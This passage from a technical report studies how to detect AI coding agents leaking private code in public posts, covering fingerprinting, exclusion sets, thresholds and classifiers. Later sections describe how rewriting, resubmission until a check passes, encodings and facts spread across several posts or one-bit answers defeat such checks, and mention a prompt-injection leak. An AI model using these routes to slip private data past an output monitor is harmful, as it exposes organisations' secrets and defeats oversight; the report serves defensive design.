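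Ordinary fingerprints would not be private enough. The company can read the traffic, so whenever a fingerprint matched, it would know which piece of text was sensitive. Shu and Yao's solution is to make the fingerprints less exact:

1. The owner computes a fingerprint for each short piece of the sensitive data.
2. The owner replaces the last d bits of every fingerprint with random bits and sends the results to the company.
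3. The company computes fingerprints from the traffic and reports every one that differs from a fuzzy fingerprint by less than 2^d.
4. The owner compares the reports with the original fingerprints and discards those that don't match exactly.

The true match is always among the reports, so fuzziness does not cause the system to miss leaks. The company sees that match mixed with other text in the same range. If there are K equally plausible candidates, the company has at most a 1 in K chance of picking the sensitive one. Shorter fingerprints would also produce extra matches, but Shu and Yao point out that the owner would then have no exact fingerprint to tell the real ones apart.

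In the main accuracy test, a user uploaded 20,000 invented financial records to an outside server. The detector scored each packet of traffic by how many of its fingerprints matched the records. All 651 packets that carried records scored above 0.9. For comparison, the researchers ran the detector on web browsing by 20 people and on 517,424 emails from the energy company Enron, and no packet scored above 0.05.

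These results show that fingerprints can find exact copies of distinctive data, which are easier to detect than private code. Shu and Yao also ran these tests without the fuzzy step, so the scores don't measure how the added privacy affects detection. In other tests, they used a Wikipedia article as the sensitive text and gave the detector only some of its fingerprints. With just 10% of them, the detector still found most of the packets it found with the full set. Scores fell when a program had altered the text, for example by replacing each space with a plus sign.

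Shu and Yao limit their claims to accidental leaks, since an attacker could encrypt the data first. They also call constantly changing data, including source code, an open problem, because the owner must keep sending new fingerprints. This is less of an obstacle for code in a repository, because the repository already records every change and, judging by ReDeBug's speed, processing those changes takes little computation.

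A bigger obstacle is that fuzzy fingerprints work only when there is far more traffic than sensitive data, and an agent posts far less than a private repository contains. Suppose a post has 1,000 fingerprints and the owner wants to hide each real match among ten candidates. The ranges must then be so wide that about 100 of them cover every possible fingerprint. With 5.9 million private fingerprints, each range would contain about 59,000, so every fingerprint in the post would match something. The company would have to send them all back to the owner, who would end up doing the whole check.

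The method could still protect a small set of files, such as a pricing algorithm, if the company checked thousands of posts together, but each post would have to wait until its batch was checked before it could be published. To protect a whole private corpus, the company would do better to run the lookup itself and keep the key.

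## Can the check tell quotation of the task repository from a leak of other code?

When the task repository is public, a check can usually tell a quotation of it from copied private code, because the quoted text also occurs in the public repository. The checker looks up the post's fingerprints in the private corpus, then subtracts any that also occur in the exclusion set, the text that the agent may publish:

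`flagged = (post ∩ private corpus) − exclusion set`

Programming teachers have the same problem, because they often hand out a skeleton program that then turns up in every student's work. UC Berkeley's instructions for submitting assignments to MOSS suggest supplying the skeleton as a "base file", and MOSS then ignores any match that also occurs there. Commercial products do something similar. Forcepoint's *Ignore sections of my document when fingerprinting* tells customers to register standard text, such as a copyright statement, as an "ignored section". Otherwise, any document with the same statement could raise an alarm.

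### Building the exclusion set

The checker should winnow the hashes of the private corpus but keep every hash of the exclusion set, which covers public code. Winnowing chooses which hashes to keep by comparing each with its neighbours. Near the edge of a passage that appears in both a private and a public file, the neighbours differ, so winnowing may keep a hash from the private file and drop the same hash from the public one. The checker would then mistake a harmless quotation for private code. Keeping every hash of the exclusion set prevents this and reveals nothing secret, because the text is already public.

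Both sides also need the same normalisation and the same minimum length. Symantec software detects partial copies only if they have at least 300 characters after normalisation, according to Broadcom's *Data Loss Prevention IDM policy not doing partial matches*. The minimum also applies to excluded text. Broadcom's *IDM incidents are created on whitelisted text* describes alarms on template text that a customer had tried to exclude, and suggests lowering the minimum if the text is too short.

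The checker must not build the exclusion set from the agent's working folder, which can contain private code. One example in GitHub's *Cross-Repository Operations* uses a separate access token to fetch a shared library and puts it in a subfolder of the task repository. If that library were private and the checker hashed the whole folder, the agent could publish any of the library without being flagged. The agent could also get a private file excluded by copying it into the folder.

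The checker is safer if it downloads the task repository just before each post, without logging in, so that it receives only what the public can see. At the speed Jang and colleagues reported for ReDeBug, hashing 100,000 lines would take about nine seconds.

### One post under four rules

Suppose a post has 40 fingerprints. Thirty occur only in the public task repository, six occur both there and in a private repository, and four occur only in the private repository. Without an exclusion set, ten fingerprints match private code. Excluding those that also occur in the task repository leaves four, and the organisation has to decide whether four are enough to block the post.

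Many DLP products use a percentage threshold. Cisco's *Understand General Availability of IDM* offers a choice of 20%, 60% or 80%. If the checker applied a 20% threshold to the whole post, it would block the post before subtraction, when it scores 25%, and publish it afterwards, when it scores 10%. If the checker left the 36 excluded fingerprints out of the total, the score after subtraction would be four out of four, or 100%, so the verdict depends on whether the excluded text counts toward the total.

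Broadcom's *Adding Whitelisted.txt to exception to the IDM policy* recommends raising the percentage from 10% to 20% or 30% when excluded text still causes alarms. In the example, that change could silence a correct alarm and hide a leak.

The check can also require neighbouring fingerprints to match. With the settings used earlier (k = 10 and fingerprints 8.5 tokens apart on average), four fingerprints in a row cover about 35 tokens, or five lines. If all four match the same part of one private file, the agent has probably copied a passage. If they match four unrelated files, they are more likely to be common phrases.

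The checker should look for adjacent matches before it subtracts the public fingerprints. If the private file is a modified version of a public one, with shared and private lines alternating, subtracting first would break up the copied passage and might leave no two of the four private fingerprints next to each other. If the checker measures the whole run first, it finds up to ten matches in a row and can then identify the four that are not public.

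The checker can also give more weight to rare fingerprints. Suppose it has a sample of 999 public projects and gives each remaining fingerprint a weight of log10(1000 / (n + 1)), where n is the number of those projects that contain it. A fingerprint found in none of the projects weighs 3, and one found in 499 weighs about 0.3. A threshold of 5 would then separate four of the rare fingerprints, which total 12, from four of the common ones, which total about 1.2.

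The table shows how these rules apply to two versions of the post. In one, the four remaining fingerprints come from a copied function that occurs in no public project. In the other, they are common phrases from four different files.

| Rule for blocking the post | Copied function | Common phrases |
|---|---|---|
| Any remaining match | Block | Block |
| Remaining matches make up 20% of the post | Publish | Publish |
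| Three neighbouring matches from one private file | Block | Publish |
| Rarity weights add up to 5 | Block | Publish |

Neighbours and rarity both give the right answer here, but they would miss very short leaks. The one-line discount rule, for example, would probably produce at most one fingerprint, with a weight of no more than 3. To catch it, an organisation would have to accept more alarms about common phrases.

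MOSS has a simpler rarity rule, which ignores any passage found in more than a set number of programs (ten by default). UC Berkeley explains that such a passage is probably legitimate sharing. A leak check should count only public projects when applying this rule. Otherwise, if a company used a confidential internal library in fifty of its private repositories, MOSS's default would ignore the library.

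### Libraries and boilerplate

Much of a private corpus may already be public code, because developers often "vendor" libraries (copy their files into their own repositories). In *Beyond Dependencies*, Jahanshahi, Reid and Mockus (2024) traced copied files across nearly 108 million open-source projects. Of about 16 billion distinct file versions, 6.9% occurred in more than one project, and each of those had spread to an average of 24 other projects. About 80% of projects contained at least one copied file. These figures are minimums because the researchers counted only exact copies.

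The 6.9% figure understates copying because it counts each version once, however many projects contain it. The same data include almost 24 billion copies, so about 60% of files in these projects came from somewhere else. An earlier study of 4.5 million GitHub projects put the share at 70%, according to *On Inter-dataset Code Duplication and Data Leakage in Large Language Models* (2024). Private repositories may contain less copied code than public ones, but an organisation that excludes only the task repository should still expect many harmless matches.

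Licence auditors have long dealt with such matches. They search a company's software for open-source code that it may have used without following the licence. In AboutCode's *Importance of snippet matching for software provenance analysis*, the audit firm nexB reports that a leading commercial tool produced at least ten false matches for every true one. Some came from boilerplate, such as standard headers and lists of imports. Others arose because there was only one way to call an API, the set of functions that a library offers to other programs. The ratio comes from the firm's experience, not a controlled test, and a leak check would run on a different mix of code.

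The firm recommends identifying whole packages and files first and comparing snippets only in the code that remains. A leak check could do the same by adding the published versions of every vendored library to the exclusion set. It should exclude the published text rather than the company's private copy, so that any changes the company made still count as private.

Simple functions cause many false matches, even between unrelated programs. *JC-Finder* (Zhao, Li and colleagues, 2025) compared a Java project for environmental data with Infinispan, a data storage system the project does not use. Of the project's 1,066 functions, 417 (39.1%) resembled functions in Infinispan. Most were trivial, such as functions that only return or set a value. The project had copied code from another library, netcdf, but only about a fifth of the project's functions matched that library, so no percentage threshold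 could have flagged netcdf without also flagging Infinispan.

Zhao and colleagues' tool filters out trivial code and compares whole classes, which are groups of related functions and data. In a test on 1,000 projects, 69.8% of the library copies it reported were real, compared with 27.0% for a tool that compared single functions. It found 98.6% of the known copies, while the other tool found 70.6%. The test may overstate this second advantage, because the researchers used their own class comparison to find candidates for the list of known copies.

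A leak check can borrow the filtering but not the focus on whole classes, since an agent may paste only a few lines. *Project-wise Comparison of Software Birthmarks Using Weighted Partial Similarity* (Fedorov, Monden and colleagues, 2026) gives larger files more weight because small, generic ones often match by accident. This helps to find copied projects, but it would make a leaked configuration file or a short pricing function harder to detect.

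### Generated code

Two programs can also match because the same tool generated parts of both. *Jupyter Notebooks on GitHub* (2020) describes a study in which 9% of Python files were near-copies of one another. The researchers inspected a sample of those files, and most contained start-up code generated by Django, a tool for building websites.

An organisation can run each generator on an empty project and add the output to the exclusion set. It shouldn't exclude every generated file, because some generators use a description of a private service to write code for connecting to it, and that code contains the service's addresses and field names.

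### Private copies of public projects

Companies often prepare their changes to a public project in a private copy, called a private fork or mirror. GitHub (2024) released an app for managing these mirrors. It lets a company review its changes in private and remove any code, keys or documents that should not be public before contributing the rest to the original project.

Nearly all the text in such a mirror is public. If the exclusion set contains the original project, subtraction leaves only the company's own changes. The checker needs to exclude the original of every mirror in the private corpus, even when the agent is working on something else. Otherwise an agent that quoted a well-known public project in an unrelated discussion would appear to be leaking the company's mirror.

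The company's changes are harder to handle because the mirror exists to publish some of them. Posting a change is a leak until a reviewer approves it, after which posting the same text is a contribution. The problem is larger when a company open-sources a whole project, because every line of the release then matches private code.

The checker has to use the approval itself to determine which code may be published. When a reviewer approves a commit for publication to a given destination, the system can add that commit's hashes to the destination's exclusion set. It should not add hashes from the whole private repository, which may still contain keys and documents that the reviewer removed before publication.

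GitHub's *What happens to forks when a repository is deleted or changes visibility* warns that making a private repository public exposes all its commits, including those made in its forks. An organisation should therefore check the full history, not only the current files, before it makes a repository public.

### Keeping the exclusion set up to date

Suppose a company builds its exclusion set overnight and publishes an approved change at noon. If an agent quotes the change that afternoon, the checker will block a harmless post. Downloading the task repository before each post solves this for that repository, but the organisation still has to update the rest of the set. DLP software has the same weakness. Cisco's *Create an Indexed Document Match Identifier* tells customers to rerun the indexer whenever their source files change, and says they can automate this.

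If the exclusion set updates automatically and includes every public comment, a passage leaked in a comment will join the set at the next update, and the checker will then allow any number of repeats. The organisation can avoid this by limiting the set to reviewed files and comments written by people, leaving out the agent's own posts.

A repository can also go from public to private. Its public forks stay public, as GitHub explains, so the old code remains available. The checker can keep the old code in the exclusion set but should not add anything written after the repository became private.

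### Code the model wrote independently

An agent can produce code that matches a private file it has never read. *LiCoEval* (Xu, Gao and colleagues, 2024) tested how closely such code can match the original, using WizardCoder, a model whose training data are public. The researchers gave the model the opening of a Python file, including a function's name and description, and asked it to write the function. The training data contained the originals of 10,000 functions, and a search of the data found nothing similar to another 10,000.

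When WizardCoder had not seen the original code, its output was generally less similar to it, but some outputs still scored the maximum of 1. Such matches were easier than normal because the model received the original's name and description. However, WizardCoder is weak by current standards, and a better model may arrive at the usual solution more often.

Xu and colleagues then looked for a level of similarity that would rule out coincidence. They required the original function to have more than ten lines and several branches, and the pair to have a text similarity above 0.6 and at least one identical comment. This standard was met by 24 functions from the training data and none of the unseen ones. In a second round with two models, all 33 matches again came from the training data. Eight developers and lawyers reviewed those 33 pairs without knowing their origin, and on average ruled out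 independent creation in 32.

A match that meets this standard is strong evidence of copying, and identical comments would be a useful signal for a leak check. But most leaks of a few lines would not meet the standard, and the checker cannot rule out coincidence in those cases from the text alone.

Telling the agent to write original code is unlikely to help. *On the Possibility of Breaking Copyleft Licenses When Reusing Code* (2025) measured how closely ChatGPT's Java code resembled existing code. Most similarity scores were close to zero, and explicitly asking for original code made no significant difference.

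Programs that do the same job resemble each other even when they share no long passages. In *A Low Similarity Score Does Not Show Independence after Source-Conditioned Repository Rewriting*, Moumoula, Nikiema and colleagues (2026) studied six open-source Python projects. For each one, a researcher wrote an independent program from a description of what it should do. These programs used 54% of the original's outside libraries and contained about half of its distinctive names, text strings and numbers. Unrelated projects used 9.8% of the original's outside libraries.

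A checker that treated such details as signs of a leak would often flag code that merely solved the same problem. Long runs of matching tokens are better evidence, but the study cannot show how often they occur by chance in such programs, because the researchers accepted only independent versions with no measurable overlap of this kind. They also compared AI-written versions of different projects using JPlag, a tool that looks for shared runs of tokens and ignores variable names. The median similarity was 3.0% and the highest was 10.5%, so low JPlag scores are weak evidence of a leak.

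Courts have faced a similar problem in copyright cases. In *Computer Associates v. Altai*, which Moumoula and colleagues cite, the court set aside the parts of the programs dictated by efficiency or outside constraints before comparing the rest. A leak check can partly imitate this by adding the standard examples from each library's documentation to the exclusion set.

### When the task repository is not safe to quote

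In the cases so far, the task repository has been public. If it is private and the post is public, quoting it is a leak. GitHub lets a workflow read one repository and write to another, and the workflow's author can let the agent choose the destination while it runs. An agent that finds a bug while working on a private product might report it to the public project that caused it and include the failing code from the product. A checker that always allowed quotations of the task repository would allow that post.

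The distinction matters because GitHub's settings can let an agent read code outside the task repository. The setting "current" limits the agent's GitHub tools to the repository where the workflow runs, which may be private, and "public" limits them to public repositories. The default, "all", covers everything the agent's token can reach, although GitHub requires extra authentication before the tools can read other private repositories.

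Even a public project can have private code. Maintainers usually prepare fixes for serious security flaws in private and release them once users can update. If an agent publicly quotes such a fix before its release, attackers can learn where the flaw is.

Embargoed fixes are hard to detect because almost all their text is public. Suppose a fix changes a single `<` to `<=`. With k = 10, only the ten k-grams that contain the changed token are new. The winnowed index would contain at least one of them about 85% of the time, but usually no more than two, so a rule that required three neighbouring private matches would almost always miss the fix. For these fixes, the organisation should therefore store every hash, keep the index in a protected service, and block a post on a single match.

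The agent might also find the flaw on its own and write the same fix without having seen the private one. Publishing that fix would do the same harm as leaking the private one, so the checker should block it anyway.

Unreleased features cause similar problems. All branches (parallel versions) of a public GitHub repository are public, so teams keep unfinished work in a private copy or on their own computers. An agent working there sees public and private branches in what looks like a single repository.

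Deleted material is harder to classify. Leon shows in *Anyone can Access Deleted and Private Repository Data on GitHub* that people can still retrieve data from deleted forks and repositories, and from some private ones. IT Brew's *Watch out data from deleted GitHub repositories might remain online forever* (2024) reports that the researchers found internal code from large companies that did not know it was public. The researchers also found 40 working API keys in deleted forks of three repositories belonging to a large AI company.

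A stranger could in principle find such data, but a new public comment would make the data much easier to find. The exclusion set should therefore contain what a repository currently shows visitors, not everything an expert could recover from it. If an agent quotes a deleted file, someone should review the post before it goes out.

### What readers may already see

The checker should test whether the people who can read the destination are already allowed to see the passage. For a public post, it needs to find the passage in at least one public source that the organisation accepts as legitimate. It doesn't matter whether the passage comes from the task repository. In the example with 40 fingerprints, the 36 that occur in the task repository are safe because that repository is public. If it were private, the checker would have no reason to subtract any of them.

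Finding a passage on the internet is not enough reason to exclude it from the check, because the person who posted it may have had no right to. Fedorov and colleagues cite a study of Java projects which estimated that 29.6% of code fragments may have come from other projects without permission. An exclusion set made from all public code would also contain the organisation's own past leaks. It is safer to build the set from the organisation's public repositories and the official releases of known libraries.

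This test checks what a post reveals, not where the agent found the text. For example, the six fingerprints discussed above occur in both repositories. The agent may have read them in the private one, but publishing them would still reveal no private code. Stanford's *A System for Detecting Software Similarity* makes the same point about MOSS, which "has no way of knowing why codes are similar", and says that a person must look at the code before accusing a student of plagiarism.

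Tools that try to identify the source of a piece of code often have to guess. *Open Source, Hidden Costs* (2025), a review of research on open-source licences, notes that a single snippet often leads back to several repositories. *CodeGenLink* (2025) searches the web for the likely origin of AI-written code, but only a few of the links that a model suggests are likely to be the true source. When several projects contain the same file, the code scanner SCANOSS normally chooses the one released first. That is a reasonable guess for public code, but the agent may have read a later copy.

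Zhao and colleagues needed two experts and two months to establish what had been copied in their 1,000 test projects. Similarity alone was not enough, so the experts relied on file paths, change logs, copyright notices and author lists. A short public comment usually has none of these. Labels that record what the agent has read could narrow the possible sources, but only the organisation's own approvals can show whether anyone agreed to publish the code.

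## How do rewriting and paraphrase defeat the comparison?

Fingerprints match only where a post repeats a run of tokens exactly, so an agent that publishes private code in different words can get past them. An attacker may have asked the agent to reword the code, but agents also reword code during ordinary work.

### Why small edits break long matches

A k-gram's hash depends on every one of its k tokens. Each token belongs to as many as k k-grams, so replacing a single token can change k hashes. If each token changes independently with probability p, a k-gram survives only if all its tokens stay the same:

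`P(k-gram survives) = (1 − p)^k`

With k = 10, 35% of k-grams survive when p = 0.1 and 3% when p = 0.3. A checker that indexes every k-gram needs only one surviving k-gram to find a match. If an agent posted a 50-token private passage changed this way, the checker would find a match 98% of the time at p = 0.1 and 33% of the time at p = 0.3. A winnowed index, which keeps about one k-gram in 8.5, would find matches less often in both cases.

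Real edits are rarely independent, and their spacing matters as much as their number. With k = 10, a 100-token passage has 91 k-grams. Changing ten adjacent tokens in the middle destroys 19 of them, but changing every tenth token destroys all 91. Renaming variables is closer to changing every tenth token, because the same names recur throughout the code.

### From an exact copy to an English description

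Researchers call copied code a clone and distinguish four types, which run from a copy with a new layout (Type I) to code that does the same job in a different way (Type IV). Suppose a private repository contains this function:

```
def final_price(price, orders, days_since_return):
    if orders > 3 and days_since_return > 90:
        price *= 0.88
    return round(price, 2)
```

It has 29 tokens and therefore 20 k-grams. A checker could compare it with a post in three ways. A text match looks for identical k-grams, ignoring spacing. A normalised match also replaces every name with V before comparing. A syntax-tree match parses the code into a tree and looks for similar trees. In this tree, the `if` statement is a branch of the function, and the condition is a branch of the `if` statement.

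A Type I copy differs only in layout and comments. If only the layout has changed, all three methods find the whole function. A leak check should keep comments in case they are confidential, but then a new comment between two lines of the function can break as many as nine k-grams. The checker can avoid this by hashing the code twice, once with comments and once without.

A Type II copy has new names as well:

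```
def total(t, n, gap):
    if n > 3 and gap > 90:
        t *= 0.88
    return round(t, 2)
```

Only eight tokens have changed, but the longest unchanged run is now five tokens, so the text match finds nothing. The normalised match still finds all 20 k-grams. An index that leaves out names but requires ten matching lines would still miss this four-line function.

In a Type III copy, somebody has also added, removed or changed statements:

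```
def total(t, n, gap):
    rate = 0.88
    if n > 3 and gap > 90:
        t = t * rate
    return round(t, 2)
```

The normalised match now finds two k-grams. One is the first line, which matches any function with three inputs. The other is the whole `if` line plus the first name on the next line. The syntax-tree match does better because the condition and the last line kept their structure.

A Type IV copy gives the same results but has a different structure:

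```
def total(t, n, gap):
    loyal = min(n - 3, gap - 90) > 0
    return round(t * (1 - 0.12 * loyal), 2)
```

The normalised match finds only the first line. The syntax trees share little besides the three inputs and the final rounding.

Finally, the agent could write: "Customers with more than three orders get 12% off if they haven't returned anything in the past 90 days." This leaves no code to parse, and 90 is the only number still in its original form, but a competitor would learn the whole rule.

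| Version | Text match | Normalised match | Syntax-tree match |
|---|---|---|---|
| Type I (new layout) | 20 of 20 k-grams | 20 of 20 k-grams | Whole function |
| Type II (new names) | None | 20 of 20 k-grams | Whole function |
| Type III (changed statements) | None | 2 of 20 k-grams | Condition and last line |
| Type IV (new structure) | None | 1 of 20 k-grams | Inputs and rounding |
| English description | None | None | Nothing |

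An agent can produce any of these versions without trying to evade a check. If a user asks why a price changed, an English description is the right answer. An agent that adapts a private function for a public project may rename the variables to match the project's style.

### Plagiarism detectors and automated rewriting

Most of the evidence on how well matching survives rewriting comes from programming courses. Teachers used to assume that disguising a copied program took as much skill as writing a new one. Devore-McDonald and Berger (2020) showed in *Mossad* that a program could disguise a copy in minutes.

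Their program, also called Mossad, adds lines that don't affect what the code does and checks the similarity score as it goes. They ran it on 15 student solutions to three C assignments. MOSS, the plagiarism detector that uses winnowing, gave the altered programs an average similarity of 15.4%, compared with an average of 26.2% for the most similar pairs of genuine student programs. Thirty PhD students training as teaching assistants then graded a mixture of programs, and none reported anything odd about the altered ones.

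Mossad defeated MOSS by adding lines that split the copied code into runs too short to match, while leaving every original line in place. It also worked against three other detectors. Devore-McDonald and Berger found a partial remedy, which is to compile each program with strong optimisation, so that lines with no effect are removed, and compare the resulting machine-level instructions. But the compiler also adds standard instructions of its own, which cause false matches, and the snippets in a comment often won't compile.

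Sağlam and Schmid (2025), in *Evaluating Software Plagiarism Detection in the Age of AI*, added two other countermeasures from their earlier work to the similarity tool JPlag and tested them. The first works out which statements depend on each other, removes statements that have no effect, and puts the rest in a standard order. The second joins neighbouring matches separated by a small gap.

The experiments used six sets of student programs and three kinds of rewriting. The first inserted statements that did nothing, the second refactored the code (restructured it without changing its behaviour), and the third had GPT-4 rewrite the programs using 15 prompts. The table gives the range of median similarities between the rewritten programs and their originals. For unrelated programs, the medians ran from 0% to about 16%.

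| Kind of rewriting | JPlag alone | With the most effective countermeasures |
|---|---|---|
| Inserted statements | 5–20% | 74–100% |
| Automated refactoring | 14–35% | 25–43% |
| Rewriting by GPT-4 | 20–67% | 23–84% |

The countermeasures almost completely undid the insertions, because Sağlam and Schmid knew what kind of change to look for. GPT-4 disguised the programs less well on average, but its changes were more varied and harder to reverse. On the assignment where GPT-4 disguised programs best, the countermeasures raised median similarity only from 20% to 23%. Joining matches across gaps also made unrelated programs look slightly more alike, raising their median similarity by up to 6.6 percentage points.

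Refactoring can be reversed in much the same way as insertion. *Same Same But Different* (Maisch, Schmid and colleagues, 2025) presents a tool that turns each program into a graph of its structure and data flow, then rewrites the graph into a standard form, for example by turning every `for` loop into a `while` loop. In the paper's example, two small refactorings of a short function leave no matching run of three tokens, so a detector that requires runs of at least three would report 0% similarity. After the tool processes both versions, they are identical.

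With the tool, the median scores of automatically refactored copies and unrelated programs differed by 76 to 92 percentage points. This is close to a best case, since the test used only refactorings that the tool can reverse. The improvement against GPT-4 was negligible. The tool's rules are written for Java, and Maisch and colleagues expect other languages to need their own.

Comparing syntax trees does not avoid the problem either. In *Can Code Evaluation Metrics Detect Code Plagiarism?*, Ebrahim and Joy (2026) tested the detectors JPlag and Dolos and five general measures of code similarity on pairs of Java programs sorted into six levels of disguise. Every method got worse from the fourth level, where the copier starts to split, merge or reorganise functions. Three methods beat JPlag overall, but the measure based entirely on the number of edits needed to turn one syntax tree into the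 other did not. After simple clean-up of the code, the best overall was CrystalBLEU, which compares runs of tokens but ignores the most common ones. A leak check that gives more weight to rare fingerprints uses the same idea.

### Rewriting by newer models

In *Detection of LLM-assisted Code Plagiarism Using k-gram Software Birthmarks*, Fedorov, Monden and colleagues (2026) used three small models newer than GPT-4: ChatGPT-5.1-Codex-Mini, DeepSeek-V4-Flash and Claude Haiku 4.5. Each model rewrote 352 Java files with instructions to change the syntax, format and structure. The researchers then compiled the results and compared k-grams of bytecode, the instructions that the Java compiler produces.

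The researchers measured performance with a score that combines the share of copies found with the share of unrelated files correctly cleared, where 1 is perfect. The best setting was k = 2, with an average score of 0.83, and the score fell gradually for larger k. Short k-grams do well against rewriting because more of them survive. At p = 0.3, the survival formula gives 49% for 2-grams and 3% for 10-grams. The 0.83 average includes one method that depended heavily on the order of instructions and did very badly. The best method, which measured only how many k-grams two files shared, averaged about 0.95, excluding k = 1.

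These figures are encouraging for comparing two files already in hand, though somewhat optimistic because the researchers chose the best threshold for each setting after seeing the results. But a leak check has to search a whole corpus. Java has about 200 bytecode instructions, so there are only about 40,000 possible pairs. A large private repository would contain most of the common ones, so almost any post would match.

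Moumoula and colleagues ran the experiment closest to a coding agent's normal work. Agents rewrote six open-source Python projects with the original open in their workspace, and none of the prompts asked them to hide anything. On one project, the researchers tried three prompts with five agents. The median JPlag similarity was 64% when the agents had to keep the same files and rewrite line by line, and 22% when they could redesign the project from the ground up.

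The researchers then repeated the second prompt on all six projects, with three agents and three runs each. The 54 rewrites had a median similarity of 12.6% to their originals, and 22 of them scored no higher than 10.5%, a level that unrelated projects can reach. Forty-six of the rewrites passed tests that compared their behaviour with the original's, although the tests ran only 20% to 58% of the original code.

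The scores also varied widely by chance. Three runs of the same agent on the same project, with the same prompt, scored 48.2%, 2.2% and 38.7%. For every combination of agent and project, at least one of the three runs scored below 18%. An attacker can therefore rerun an agent until a version passes the check, and an organisation learns very little from testing its checker on a single rewrite.

Moumoula and colleagues conclude that a high similarity score is evidence of copying, but a low one is not evidence of independence. This also matters in licence disputes. In March 2026 the maintainer of chardet, a Python library, used a coding agent to rewrite it and released the result under a more permissive licence. When the original author objected, the maintainer cited a JPlag similarity of 1.29%. A score that low is consistent with independent work, but rewrites made with the original at hand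 can score almost as low.

Even at a median of 12.6%, about an eighth of the code was in matching runs of at least 12 tokens when JPlag ignored names. A checker might find a long match if an agent published an entire rewritten repository, but it would be far less likely to find one in a single rewritten function.

### Filters that block exact copies

GitHub's Copilot filter for public code is the closest tool in everyday use to a fingerprint check on a model's output. *Preventing Verbatim Memorization in Language Models Gives a False Sense of Privacy* (Ippolito, Tramèr and colleagues, 2022) tested the filter with a well-known function from the video game Quake. Copilot had learned the function in training, and the filter stopped it from completing an exact copy. But when the researchers gave it the opening lines in a different style, for example with French variable names, Copilot continued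 in that style and the filter didn't block the function.

Copilot sometimes got past the filter even when nobody had changed the prompt. It changed capitalization or spacing, or made small mistakes, but otherwise copied the text.

The researchers then built a stricter filter to test whether GitHub's implementation was at fault. This filter blocks any token that would complete a ten-token run found in an index of the training data, so the model has to choose another token. Storing every ten-token run from the 800 gigabytes of training text would have taken about 40 gigabytes, but the researchers kept only frequently repeated runs, which took 1.6 gigabytes.

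Such a filter blocks every run of tokens in its index, and on average the models' output became less similar to the training text. Some outputs were still close copies, because the model changed about one token in ten and carried on. It might misspell a word or write "&" for "and". In output from models without the filter, the researchers found up to twice as many memorised passages when they counted close copies as well as exact ones. They warn that their cut-off for a close copy is imprecise and may count too many or too few.

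A leak check can create the same problem if it lets the agent try again. Resubmission works for GitHub's credential scanner because a post without the credential is safe. But if a checker told an agent that lines 4 to 9 matched private code, the agent might rename a few variables to complete its task, and the next version would pass. The organisation would do better to hold the first blocked post for a person to review. If it allows another attempt, it can compare the new post with the private file that matched first, using much shorter k-grams than would be practical for the whole corpus.

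### Could a better matcher close the gap?

*LLM Censorship* (Glukhov, Shumailov and colleagues, 2023) argues that no filter can reliably judge a language model's output by its meaning. The paper is about harmful content, such as instructions for crimes, but its two main arguments also apply to private code.

According to Rice's theorem, a result from 1953, no algorithm can correctly decide for every program whether its behaviour has a given property, if some programs have that property and others lack it. "Gives the same results as our discount function" is such a property, so a perfect detector of Type IV copies is impossible.

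The theorem strictly applies only to idealised computers with unlimited memory. Glukhov and colleagues acknowledge this but point out that judging what a program does is also hard in practice, as antivirus developers know. A checker could run a posted function and a private one on the same inputs and compare the results, which would expose many Type IV copies of simple functions. But it would first have to guess which of thousands of private functions to run, and most snippets in comments can't run on their own.

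The second argument is that a filter based on meaning has to forbid everything or permit everything if the model can apply any reversible code that a user describes. An encrypted copy of a forbidden text gives the same information to anyone who can decrypt it, so the filter should forbid the copy too. But for any permitted text, some reversible code turns a forbidden text into it, and the reader may know how to reverse that code. The filter should therefore forbid the permitted text as well.

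The proof assumes that the filter doesn't know which encoding the reader uses. An attacker who plants instructions in a public issue has to describe the encoding there or refer to it, and a checker could read the issue too. Glukhov and colleagues accept that this second result does not cover filters that examine both input and output, though they expect such filters to have other weaknesses. Ordinary encryption also produces long unreadable strings that look out of place in a bug report, so a checker could hold any post that contains one. An attacker could respond by hiding the information in normal sentences, which is harder to detect but also harder for the agent to do correctly.

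### Private facts spread over several posts

Even a filter that classified every post correctly could miss a leak spread across several of them. Glukhov and colleagues call this kind of attack a Mosaic Prompt, in which a user asks for harmless pieces in separate conversations and then puts them together. In the discount example, an agent might mention in one comment that a test needs a customer with four orders, say in another that 90 days is the cut-off for returns, and use a price reduced by 12% in a third. No single comment gives away the rule, but someone who reads all three can work it out.

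In the extreme case, the agent can post only one of two approved messages, such as "confirmed" and "not confirmed". If the attacker can make the choice depend on a private fact, each post reveals one bit, the answer to a yes-or-no question. Suppose the attacker already knows the form of the discount rule and needs only its three numbers. With 20 possible values for the orders, 365 for the days and 100 for the percentage, there are 730,000 combinations, and 20 posts are enough to identify the right one.

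A checker can detect some copied pieces spread across posts by keeping a record of earlier posts. If five comments each contain a different part of the same private file, their fingerprints will match neighbouring positions in that file, and the checker can join them as it would join matches within one post. It should do this across all the organisation's agents and public repositories, since the attacker can choose where to ask. Keeping a record doesn't help with pieces shorter than k tokens or facts expressed in new words. Limiting how many posts an agent can make would slow the attacker, but 20 comments is not unusual for an agent that answers issues every day.

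Mosaic attacks have practical limits too. Glukhov and colleagues point out that the attacker has to know what to ask for and how the pieces fit together. A stranger who knows nothing about a private repository can't ask about the third number in its pricing rule. But a coding agent that has read the repository may be able to supply the missing structure, and the attacker can then ask about the details.

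### Accidental leaks and worst cases

These theoretical results show that, in the worst case, a determined attacker with a capable agent can get past any check that examines only the text of each post. They don't measure how often real leaks are disguised this way. An agent that pastes a private function into the wrong repository by mistake has no reason to disguise it. GitLost did involve an attacker, but the agent still copied the private README unchanged, because nothing in the workflow gave the attacker a reason to ask for anything else.

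The plagiarism experiments have a similar bias. In nearly all of them, somebody was trying to disguise a copy, so the results don't give the detection rate for accidental leaks. None of the studies measured how often agents reword private code without being asked to. An organisation could estimate this by giving its own agents ordinary tasks that involve a private repository of invented code, then checking how much of that code appears in their posts and in what form.

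The impossibility results are therefore a poor reason to reject fingerprints for pasted code. But English descriptions defeat every matcher in the table above, and an agent writes them whenever it explains a bug or summarises a change. This can leak private logic without an attacker. If a developer asks an agent to explain in a public issue why a customer was charged the wrong amount, the agent may publish the discount rule in a single sentence.

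## Can classifiers and language-model judges catch rewritten code?

Language-model judges, which are language models used to decide whether one text reveals another, catch more rewritten code than text matching does. But in a large test from 2026, the best judge missed about a third of the functions it should have caught. A judge can also only compare a post with private code that another program has already found. The other alternatives to text matching are trained classifiers, measures of a program's structure, embeddings (numerical summaries of meaning), and tests that run both pieces of code.

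### Classifiers trained on private text

A classifier learns to sort text from labelled examples. To build one for leaks, an organisation would label passages from its private repositories as confidential and passages from its public ones as harmless, then train a program to tell them apart. A simple classifier gives every word a weight and turns the sum into a probability:

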